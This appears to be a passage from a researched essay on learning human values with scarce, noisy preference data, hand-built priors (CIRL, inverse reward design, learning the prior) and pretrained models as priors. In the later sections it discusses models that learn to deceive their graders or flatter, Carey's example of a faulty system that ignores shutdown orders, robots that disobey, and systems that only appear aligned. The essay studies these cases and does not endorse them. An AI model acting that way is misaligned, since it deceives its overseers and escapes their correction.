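People had little part in producing the data in the lower half of the table. For many comparisons, the team took one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. For others, a GPT model scored a set of answers and the team used the worst as the rejected one. The team describes no comparison in which a person chose the better answer. People did write many of the prompts, and the team picked the final versions of the model partly by trying them out, which they call "vibe tests".

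Nor are the comparisons mainly about values. Only about 10% of them use prompts from collections on safety, and for the reasoning model Ettinger and colleagues recast preference tuning as a way to raise capabilities. The GPT judge's own training presumably drew on people's ratings, so some human judgement does reach Olmo 3 second-hand. (Whether AI-generated labels can stand in for people's is a large question of its own.)

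### The price of a judgement

Developers can buy data on people's own choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Three to five of them judged each pair, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on the 2022 cost of an earlier dataset. A comparison that AI models generate and label costs one or two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 for a team of fewer than 20 annotators.

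Having people judge all of Olmo 3's pairs at $1.30 each would have cost about $338,000. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, so money alone doesn't explain why the recipe has no human comparisons. Time may be part of the reason, since the Skywork annotators judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and would have needed about two years to judge Olmo 3's. A bigger workforce would be faster, but judgements that need a doctor or an experienced engineer would probably cost more than ordinary annotation.

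Training on a small number of human comparisons can make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on people's choices between summaries. Before training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after training on 230 comparisons, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover. They suspect that a small dataset damages an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could barely summarise before training and so had little ability to damage, showed no such drop.

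A larger budget can fix a shortage of judgements, but it helps less if the judgements are inaccurate or if nobody has judged the cases that matter.

### What a comparison can carry

A comparison between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Olmo 3's 259,922 comparisons carry at most about 32 kilobytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, roughly 730 million times as much.

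Errors reduce the figure further. Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and a single label carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between annotators in an early set of helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. At that rate, q is about 0.76 and each label carries about 0.2 bits of information. If people had labelled Olmo 3's pairs with that accuracy, the whole set would carry about 6 kilobytes.

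Counting bits alone, though, makes the shortage look worse than it is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest program that would get a pretrained model to perform well on a task. Such a program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small adjustment to the weights. The models they tested started below 30% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The program calls up arithmetic that the model had already learned from terabytes of text. If half a kilobyte is enough for that, 6 kilobytes might be plenty to call up consideration for the owner of an inbox.

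But the half-kilobyte figure includes only the finished program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many candidates and kept the ones that scored best, which they could do because the problems have known answers. Searching for the shortest program that makes a model considerate requires a way to score considerateness, and that requires the judgements that are scarce.

A count of bits also ignores what the bits are about. A million newsletter approvals did not help the assistant choose between its two hypotheses, but a written principle can help a lot. By the usual estimate of about one bit per character of English, the 33 characters of "Leave the school's messages alone" carry no more information than 33 perfect comparisons. But the woman chose that sentence because she knew what mattered to her, whereas the comparisons would come from whatever mail happened to arrive. The sentence also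 covers every future message from the school. Some existing data includes written explanations of people's preferences. HelpSteer3 annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which comes to at least 1.2 million words for the whole collection.

### Unstable and mistaken judgements

People often disagree with each other about which answer is better, and with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of personalised answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

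The table applies the formulas above to these rates. Several of the rates come from small samples (the figures for two researchers are based on 50 pairs per task), so only the rough order matters.

| What people judged | Whose answers matched | Agreement | Information per label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Two researchers | 80% | 0.49 bits |
| Personalised answers | The same person, three days apart | 68% | 0.28 bits |
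| Helpfulness | Annotators of Anthropic's data | 63% | 0.20 bits |
| Summaries | Two researchers | 60% | 0.15 bits |
| Persuasiveness | Different annotators | 56% | 0.09 bits |

HelpSteer3-Preference reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly due to careful recruitment and partly due to filtering. For each pair, the team kept the three annotations that agreed best. If even those were too far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model, but it also removes many of the cases in which people's values differ.

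If annotators' errors are independent, adding annotators is a simple way to reduce them. When each annotator is right with probability q = 0.76, the majority of three is right about 85% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove errors that annotators share, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many errors are shared. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, which found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and that wording affects their choices. For example, "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different decisions. Annotators may also mean different things by "helpful", such as informative or comforting.

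In an analysis of two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Purely random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out. The result doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But people may have no stable preference on some contested questions, and spending more on annotation would not produce trustworthy labels for those.

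Annotators also reward answers for their style. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which an assertive tone and polished writing swayed people's ratings. Flattering answers and answers with well-hidden mistakes could also win comparisons, because a comparison records only which answer the person preferred. Suppose a woman asks whether her angry reply to a colleague was fair, and she prefers the answer that says it was. The record would be the same whether that answer was honest or flattering. A trustworthy label must not have this kind of error, because a model that learns to flatter will produce more of the answers she misjudges.

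### Cases nobody has judged

Existing comparisons cover some situations much better than others. The HelpSteer3 team removed potentially unsafe requests and answers, so their annotators did not judge how an assistant should handle them. Other datasets, including the safety prompts in Olmo 3, do cover such cases. Real user requests are also a lopsided sample. In one intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, the Olmo team counted about 4,560 appearances by four characters from one video game, Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri. The team then limited every character to ten appearances.

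The lack of comparisons on difficult tasks is a more serious gap. Each Skywork comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's reasoning models produced responses that averaged more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps 7,500 words, which would take about half an hour just to read. An annotator can skip the reasoning and judge the final answer, but only if a person can judge that answer. No one can settle in five minutes whether a long program contains a hidden flaw or whether a plan will turn out well in five years. Comparisons are therefore concentrated on tasks that people can evaluate quickly. Tools that help people judge harder work may widen the range, but without them, human judgements will cover a shrinking share of a system's work as it takes on harder tasks.

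### Fifteen million votes

If the main problem were too few judgements, a much larger set should help. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this with votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million comparisons, about 370 times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference. They then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on comparisons from other sources.

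With more votes, models of every size got better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic, and their error on these tests fell as a power law. On questions with a known correct answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any test, the 7-billion one improved a little on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion one improved on all of them. On tests of subjective preference, more votes didn't help at any size, and the error sometimes rose.

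Training on a huge supply of human votes made the models better at judging which answers are correct, but not at predicting which answers people like. Wang, Lin and colleagues trace part of this to style. The crowd ratings in their tests favour long and heavily formatted answers, while their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on. Once they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted human judgements better than the 7-billion one, but extra training data still brought no improvement, which they leave as an open question.

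They also trained a model on votes from the mathematics board alone, and it predicted the crowd's preferences in general conversation as well as a model trained on the whole network (62.9% against 62.8%, where guessing would give 50%). The model probably learned a general sense of what a good answer looks like from the mathematics votes, but little about when to break bad news or whose interests come first.

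The votes were useful as a starting point for further training. When Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, starting from the vote-trained version raised its accuracy on crowd preferences from 64.8% to 66.7%. Across their tests, the benefit was larger when the later dataset was small, as it should be if the votes act as a learned prior.

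They also fine-tuned the same model, without the votes, on three preference datasets of different sizes.

| Comparisons | Crowd preferences | Correct mathematical answers | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| About 800,000 | 68.1% | 79.4% | 60.5% |

With over a hundred times as many comparisons, the model gained almost ten points on mathematics and lost nine on harmlessness. Its score on another safety test stayed between 92% and 94% across the datasets. This is weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because the datasets differ in more than size. For example, GPT-4 rather than people labelled the middle one.

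Votes from a different forum can even make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and all three performed worse than before the training. Reddit scores also reward humour and visibility, and restricting the topics or filtering by score did not solve the problem.

### Skills without a checker

Step (2) is also less secure than it looks from the Olmo 3 figures, because many skills have no checker. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, since no program can verify its creativity, pace and plot. Chat made up 29% of the tasks in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning, and a language model had to score the responses. The Olmo team also accepted lower benchmark scores in exchange for shorter answers, because people who tried the models nearly always preferred the shorter ones. For skills like these,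 developers depend on the same scarce and unreliable judgements that they use for values.

Some matters of intent, on the other hand, are easy to check. Once the woman has said to leave the school's messages alone, a program can count how many the assistant archived. Programs can therefore check some, but not all, of both capabilities and values, although they can check a larger share of capabilities. Pretraining text contains countless good stories for a model to learn from, whether or not anyone can score new ones. It also contains countless statements of what people value, and the main reply to the scarcity argument starts from those statements.

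### Beliefs, goals and reality

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, claim that reality corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. Counting datasets would not reveal such a difference between skills and values.

The part about beliefs rests on the fact that the world is consistent. Thousands of unrelated examples reflect the same arithmetic and physics, and even a wrong label has a cause that a good enough learner can discover. A false belief also gets in the way of whatever an agent is trying to do. If the assistant believes the school writes only on Fridays, a message on a Tuesday will show that this is wrong, and noticing the mistake will help the assistant with almost any task involving the inbox.

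Now suppose training has left the assistant with the goal of emptying the inbox. It archives every email and achieves that goal. None of its predictions fail, and no email could show that the goal is wrong. The assistant may even predict correctly that the woman wanted something else, since predicting what she wants doesn't give the assistant the goal of providing it.

If this is right, dataset sizes understate the shortage of evidence about values. A system can improve its skills using evidence from almost any environment, during and after training, but evidence about what people want has to come from people. Mistaken starting assumptions about facts would therefore tend to disappear with use, while mistaken goals would stay. This supports step (4) more directly than comparing terabytes with kilobytes does.

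The claim is weaker if the assistant's goal is to do what the woman wants. Its picture of her wishes is then a belief, and her complaint about the school's message corrects it just as the message on a Tuesday corrected the other belief. Evidence from the world would help with values too, although developers would still have to give the assistant that goal. The scarce data would be the good evidence they need to instill that one goal, and they could leave the assistant to find out the thousands of particular preferences.

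According to a version of the argument from August 2026, the main problem is flaws in training rather than the quantity of data. A training environment is never quite what its designers believe, because labels contain errors, software has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody planned for. Models become capable despite these flaws, since general capability lowers almost any training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A model accidentally trained on the wrong encyclopedia still learns something, and one that learns to deceive its grader has become cleverer. Good values don't lower the loss as reliably. A model that cared about the people grading it would sometimes tell them things they didn't want to hear, and would lose points to a model that cared only about the grade. Training would then favour the wrong goal even on the cases that people had judged.

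The scarcity argument implies that more judgements will help, but if judgements consistently favour the wrong goal, more of them will do harm. Suppose the prior gives odds of 9 to 1 that the assistant will try to help the woman rather than please her, and that each comparison shifts the odds 1% towards pleasing her. As with the slightly lopsided newsletters, about 220 comparisons cancel the prior, and after 1,000 the odds are roughly 2,300 to 1 the other way. A good prior would be valuable here, and it would keep more of its influence if judgements were scarce. Step (3) still holds on this view, because the judgements aren't trustworthy, but the remedy would be better judgements or less training on bad ones.

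The August argument relies on examples and offers no measurements. *WorldPM* reports a measurement that partly counts against it. Early in training, the models picked the voters' favourite in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. They had learned to favour longer answers, which voters preferred more often than not. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second, because the data contained enough short winners to penalise this shortcut. A preference for flattery would fade in the same way only if annotators regularly marked down pleasing falsehoods, which they can do only when they notice them.

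## What would a hand-built prior over values look like?

If trustworthy judgements stay scarce, designers can try to build some knowledge of people into a system before it learns. Each design below fixes some things by hand and leaves the rest to data, so none requires writing down everything people want.

### A shared prior over rewards

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches a person who acts as if the system weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot aims to get the person what they want, so it can learn that people want coffee in the morning without wanting any for itself.

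The designer fixes the possible situations and actions, the effects of each action, a set of possible reward functions, and a prior over that set. Solving the game also requires a model of how the person behaves. The robot only has to learn which reward function in the set is correct.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. When the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and its best policy is to act as though θ were the average, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

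A person who knows that the robot is learning from her can do better. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each item is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, when fifty of each item would be worth 50. In the optimal solution she makes one of each, losing 0.02 on her own items and gaining 4.1 on the robot's. The robot can therefore learn more from a choice meant to teach it than from the one she would naturally make. This is useful when choices are scarce, provided the robot's model of her allows for teaching.

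Leike and colleagues objected that the cooperative game would require designers to specify a prior instead of a reward. A uniform prior seems natural for paperclips and staples, but an inbox has no obvious equivalent. If the designer lists one rule about bulk mail and fifty variants of a rule about interest, a uniform prior favours interest by 50 to 1 only because of how the designer wrote the list. Leike and colleagues add that the game assumes the person knows her own reward function. If she did, she might as well give it to the system, but people are often unaware of their own preferences.

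The objection is correct, but writing a prior may be easier than writing a reward function, which has to be right. The prior only has to include the right reward function and not make it too improbable. The woman's refusal to let the assistant archive the school's message shifted the odds by a factor of 49. One such answer would more than make up for a prior that gave the right reward function a tenth of the weight it deserved.

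### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer has written as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test terrain has no lava and she never thinks of it, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

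Their robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the terrain she had in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot reasons as if she had given it β demonstrations of good driving. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula then gives a probability for each reward function she might have intended.

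Alice's terrain had no lava, so two intended rewards that differ only in how they treat lava explain her choice of reward function equally well. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay where the prior put them, as with the million newsletters. However, the robot now knows that Alice's reward function gives no information about how to treat lava.

That knowledge doesn't by itself make the robot cautious. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to three values for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10. The direct route crosses one lava square and loses 2 points for time, while a detour around the lava loses 4. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of rewards from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. The direct route then scores −12 and the detour −4, so the robot takes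 the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps with about 5% lava, and the method greatly reduced the number of runs in which the robot touched lava. It still helped when the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It did less well when Alice defined her reward using a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, and so sometimes mistook lava for the target.

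The robot is equally wary of good surprises, and would drive around a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. In the inbox, an assistant that treats leaving a message alone as the neutral option will leave the school's message where it is, but the same cautious assistant will archive it if archiving is the neutral option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They think the robot's uncertainty will be mainly useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

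### Norms and similarities borrowed from people

A designer can also take a prior from material that people made for another purpose. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues argue that any problem with a sparse or expensive signal needs a strong prior for its results to transfer to new tasks. They took theirs from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The only rule they fixed by hand was to label Gallant's actions right and Goofus's wrong. This gave them 1,387 labelled sentences, in which they replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't rely on them.

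Frazier and colleagues trained classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the rest. BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, was right 61.4% of the time before training on the comic and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people averaged 81.8%, so BERT had probably learned some of the comic's conventions along with general norms. They report that the classifiers transferred adequately, without further training, to plot outlines from a 1928 writers' manual and to summaries of science fiction. But they kept only the test sentences on which their human labellers nearly all agreed, so the results give little evidence about contested cases. Both experiments measured classification and did not test the prior in an agent that had to act.

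Another kind of prior concerns which situations resemble each other. Suppose a learner starts with a neutral prediction for every email, and the woman approves archiving a newsletter, which counts as +1. In a simple Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for predicting values from similarities, the learner's prediction for a second email is then the similarity between the two. If the learner compares emails by format, the school's message might have a similarity of 0.9 to the newsletter, and the learner will predict that she would approve archiving that too. If it compares them as a parent would, the similarity might be 0.1, and her approval will barely change its prediction for the school's message.

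In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions. People rated the actions for morality and for nine other qualities, such as honesty and fairness, and judged how similar they were to each other. The team also took similarity judgements from 16 text-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models. They gave a simple learning agent one fixed set of similarities, and it learned only the values. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose from ten actions and received a noisy version of the human rating. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the team then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

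For morality, agents with more human-like similarities scored higher on new actions (correlation 0.63). During learning, the correlation was weaker (0.36) and these agents took slightly more bad actions, which weakens the paper's claim that human-like similarities make learning safer. On new actions, the correlation was positive for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was how difficult an action is, which probably varies more from person to person.

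A control experiment shows how much the choice of similarities can matter. When the agent used people's similarity judgements, it averaged 80 out of 100 for morality while learning and took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 rounds. With the same kind of feedback, but treating descriptions of similar length as similar, it averaged 44 and took 594 bad actions. Similarity by length did better when the reward was the length of the description, so human-like similarities aren't better for every task. The experiment also used far more feedback than the woman is likely to give, since it ran for 1,000 rounds on 25 actions.

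### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano proposed a way to use people's expectations without anyone having to write them all down. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the procedure. Suppose developers have records of what thousands of employees did with their work email, and want a system that handles family email. An ordinary network trained on the work records would generalise to family email in whatever way its inductive bias favoured. Christiano's procedure adds a background text, z, that people can read. It might contain rules of thumb, estimates and facts about how people treat different messages.

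1. People read a candidate z and predict what happened to a sample of the work emails, assuming that z is true. A network learns to imitate their predictions, so that it can score z on all the records.
2. People also judge how plausible z is in itself, and a network learns to imitate those judgements.
3. A search finds the z with the highest total score.
4. People use that z to make predictions about a random sample of family emails. Another network learns to imitate them and deals with the rest.

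The search in step 3 maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where xᵢ is an email, yᵢ is what its owner did with it, and both probabilities come from people. The networks only fill in gaps between cases drawn from the same pool. People make the leap from work to family, with the help of lessons from more records than they could ever read.

The main criticism is about the size of z. A few pages can't hold everything a large network would learn from the records, so the system would probably perform worse than an ordinary one. A whole library might hold enough, but nobody could read it all and judge how likely it is to be true. Using the library would be easier, since a single prediction may need only a few pages. Christiano at first hoped another network could present such a large z in small pieces. About a year later he had moved away from this idea and expected that z would have to reflect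 the structure of the unaligned network itself. People would then have to understand the inside of a neural network, which is the hard problem interpretability research already faces.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, said on a podcast that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right. Her account, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes the idea as more a research proposal than an algorithm.

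### When the prior excludes the truth

A hand-built prior can do more harm than having none if it leaves out the correct answer. Suppose the woman wants uninteresting mail archived, but the designer thought only of two other rules, "archive bulk mail" and "archive everything", and gave each a probability of 50%. The assistant then proposes to archive messages from the school, and she objects every time. Under the bulk rule, she would object by mistake 2% of the time, and under the everything rule, 1%. Under the correct rule, she would object 98% of the time.

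The table compares this prior with one that gives the correct rule a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest equally.

| Objections so far | Correct rule excluded: bulk / everything / correct | Correct rule at 0.1%: bulk / everything / correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 49.95% / 49.95% / 0.1% |
| 1 | 67% / 33% / 0% | 63% / 31% / 6% |
| 2 | 80% / 20% / 0% | 17% / 4% / 79% |
| 3 | 89% / 11% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.1% / 99.5% |

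If the prior excludes the correct rule, each objection makes the assistant more confident that she wants bulk mail archived, because that is the better of two bad explanations. After ten objections, it is 99.9% confident. Giving the correct rule a prior probability of one in a thousand is enough to prevent this, and the assistant has almost certainly found that rule after three objections.

A designer can accidentally build a prior that rules out a person's true values. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey an order that seems to be a mistake. The robot scores actions by a weighted sum of features, so leaving out a feature amounts to being certain that its weight is zero. When the robot lacked features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse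 than a robot that always obeyed. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and it still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and records how often it would have disobeyed. If that rate isn't close to zero, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The test relies on a robot that uses no prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders. Such a robot follows the first order if any preferences could justify it. A robot with a strong prior may overrule even that order, so a prior can also make a system less responsive to the little evidence it gets.

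A mistake in the reward model can have the same effect as a missing hypothesis. Earlier work showed that a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept an order to shut down, because the order is evidence of what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this fails. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus into a plus. The faulty system expects either 2 or 54 from the gamble, so it gambles whatever the person says and whatever it believes about θ. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the game's maximum reward of 2.

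An off switch that the system can ignore doesn't help, since the faulty system expects to gain more by carrying on. A switch that it must obey raises the average result to 0.9, unless the system can bypass the point where people could use it. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same problem. He would rather make shutdown depend on one small, verified component than on the entire prior and reward model being correct.

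Even with a very broad list of reward functions, these systems can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people have no stable preference on some questions, no function on the list is correct for those questions.

### Soft priors and their cost

Sutton's history suggests another objection, that hand-coded structure eventually limits what a system can learn. The standard reply, given in the table above, is that a soft prior needn't do this, because it gives every serious possibility some probability and so data can override it.

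This reply works for the probabilities, but the designs also contain assumptions that no amount of data can change. Alice's robot assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if its sensors described terrain only by colour, probably no such sum would represent what she wants. Designers can make these assumptions less restrictive, but the system then usually needs more data. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the cooperative game to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. If all of them were equally likely, singling one out would take about 1,330 bits. At the 0.2 bits per label estimated earlier for Anthropic's comparisons, that is over 6,600 comparisons for one person's goal. A system can often help without knowing the goal exactly, and it may learn more from a person's actions than from comparisons. Still, a prior broad enough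 to avoid excluding the person's true goal may be too broad to make up for scarce data.

Shah and colleagues ran into a related problem when they had a network learn a simulated person's biases along with the reward. To learn the biases, they had to replace an exact planning method with a neural network that approximated it, and this lost much more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They recommend combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases, at least for the foreseeable future. This is some support for hand-built priors, although better networks could reduce the accuracy lost to approximation.

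### Evidence from language models

None of these experiments has built a hand-written prior over values into a large language model and shown that it improves the model's conduct. Most used grids, short lists of actions or simulated people. Computation was an early obstacle because, in the original cooperative game, the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows her reward, and also relaxed the assumption that she is rational.

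*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) brings the cooperative game closer to language models by expressing the possible intents as sentences in ordinary language. Designers no longer have to choose numerical features, so they can more easily include an intent such as "archive what I wouldn't care to read". The assistant decides whether to ask a question or act, and it still relies on a model of how users behave. To make the test more realistic, that model differs from the simulator that plays the user, but the user is still simulated.

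Wynn and colleagues also ran their morality task on nine chat models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models saw the ratings of earlier actions in their prompts and chose the next action. They made almost no bad choices. The worst model averaged 2.9 per run, and most averaged less than one. The correlation between human-like similarities and reward fell to 0.1, probably because the models had so little room to improve. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training to match human preferences. On this simple task, the chat models already had most of what the researchers had supplied by hand to the simpler agents.

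## Do pretrained models already supply a good prior over values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that AI systems learn what people value more easily than they learn to get things done, and that they learn it mostly during pretraining. If so, the chat models that made almost no bad choices in Wynn and colleagues' task may have owed much of their success to a prior that came from pretraining and that nobody had to design.

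Millidge's main reason is that people discuss values constantly. Advice columns, court judgments and family quarrels all record what somebody wanted and whether they got it, and a model can't predict such text well without learning what people tend to approve of. The woman's approvals would then only have to show which of the assistant's existing concepts she is applying, as Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018.

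Millidge also argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. Steven Byrnes leans towards the opposite view, but he notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague and is still against making one. People can therefore teach a system preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Millidge suggests that a system that is unsure about an outcome can usually assume the worst. An assistant that doesn't know whether the woman wants a message archived can leave it alone, but assuming the worst doesn't help an assistant that doesn't know how to recover a deleted message.

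His last argument is that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and that developers spend far less effort on it than on the system it trains. This is good evidence that pretrained models contain usable information about what people prefer, but weaker evidence that values are simple, because the small layer relies on what the large model has already computed.

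A rough calculation shows how many comparisons such a prior could save. Suppose a pretrained model has a million concepts that might explain the woman's choices, all equally likely. Identifying one takes about 20 bits, or 100 comparisons at the 0.2 bits per label estimated earlier. If pretraining has narrowed these to ten, about 17 comparisons are enough. Both figures assume that the comparisons distinguish between the concepts, which comparisons between newsletters wouldn't do.

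This is consistent with step (4), since the assistant needs few labels because its prior already supplies most of the information they would otherwise have to provide. But a prior learned from text may improve with scale, as skills do, and developers who want a better one should look at their training text before they write lists of reward functions.

### Pointing at a concept

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, made an earlier version of the argument and was much less confident about the outcome. He imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a person's body. The model would predict everything the person does, so it would contain their values in some sense, but nobody could find those values in it or tell a system to pursue them. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is pointing to values, not learning them.

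Researchers have found real neural networks in which one neuron, or a simple pattern across a few, responds to trees, even though no one programmed the networks to represent trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters at a distance. The position of each molecule in a trunk makes no difference to someone across a field, and a network with limited capacity can't store it. He thought there was about a 70% chance that systems trained to predict would develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

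Developers would then have to get the system to use that representation, and their labels never match it exactly. The woman sometimes approves a proposal by mistake or because she is tired, so "what she clicks yes to" fits the record better than "what she wants". The assistant can't distinguish the two concepts using a small, noisy set of approvals, and it may settle on what she wants because pretraining has made that concept readily available. If the set is large and precise, the assistant can learn her clicking habits and use them to predict her approvals more accurately.

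The labels therefore have to be good enough to indicate her values but too poor to reveal how she produces labels. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He gave this path only a 10 to 20% chance of working if networks do represent values simply, and about a 10% chance overall. He expected failure mostly to produce systems that appear to do what people want. Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of how developers collect ratings, so the rating process may be as easy for a model to represent as the values behind it.

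If Wentworth is right, a shortage of labels could even help, because a system trained on few labels has less chance to learn their flaws.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI ran a well-known test of whether pretrained knowledge can make up for bad labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was

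share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

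| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, including some on ethics | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

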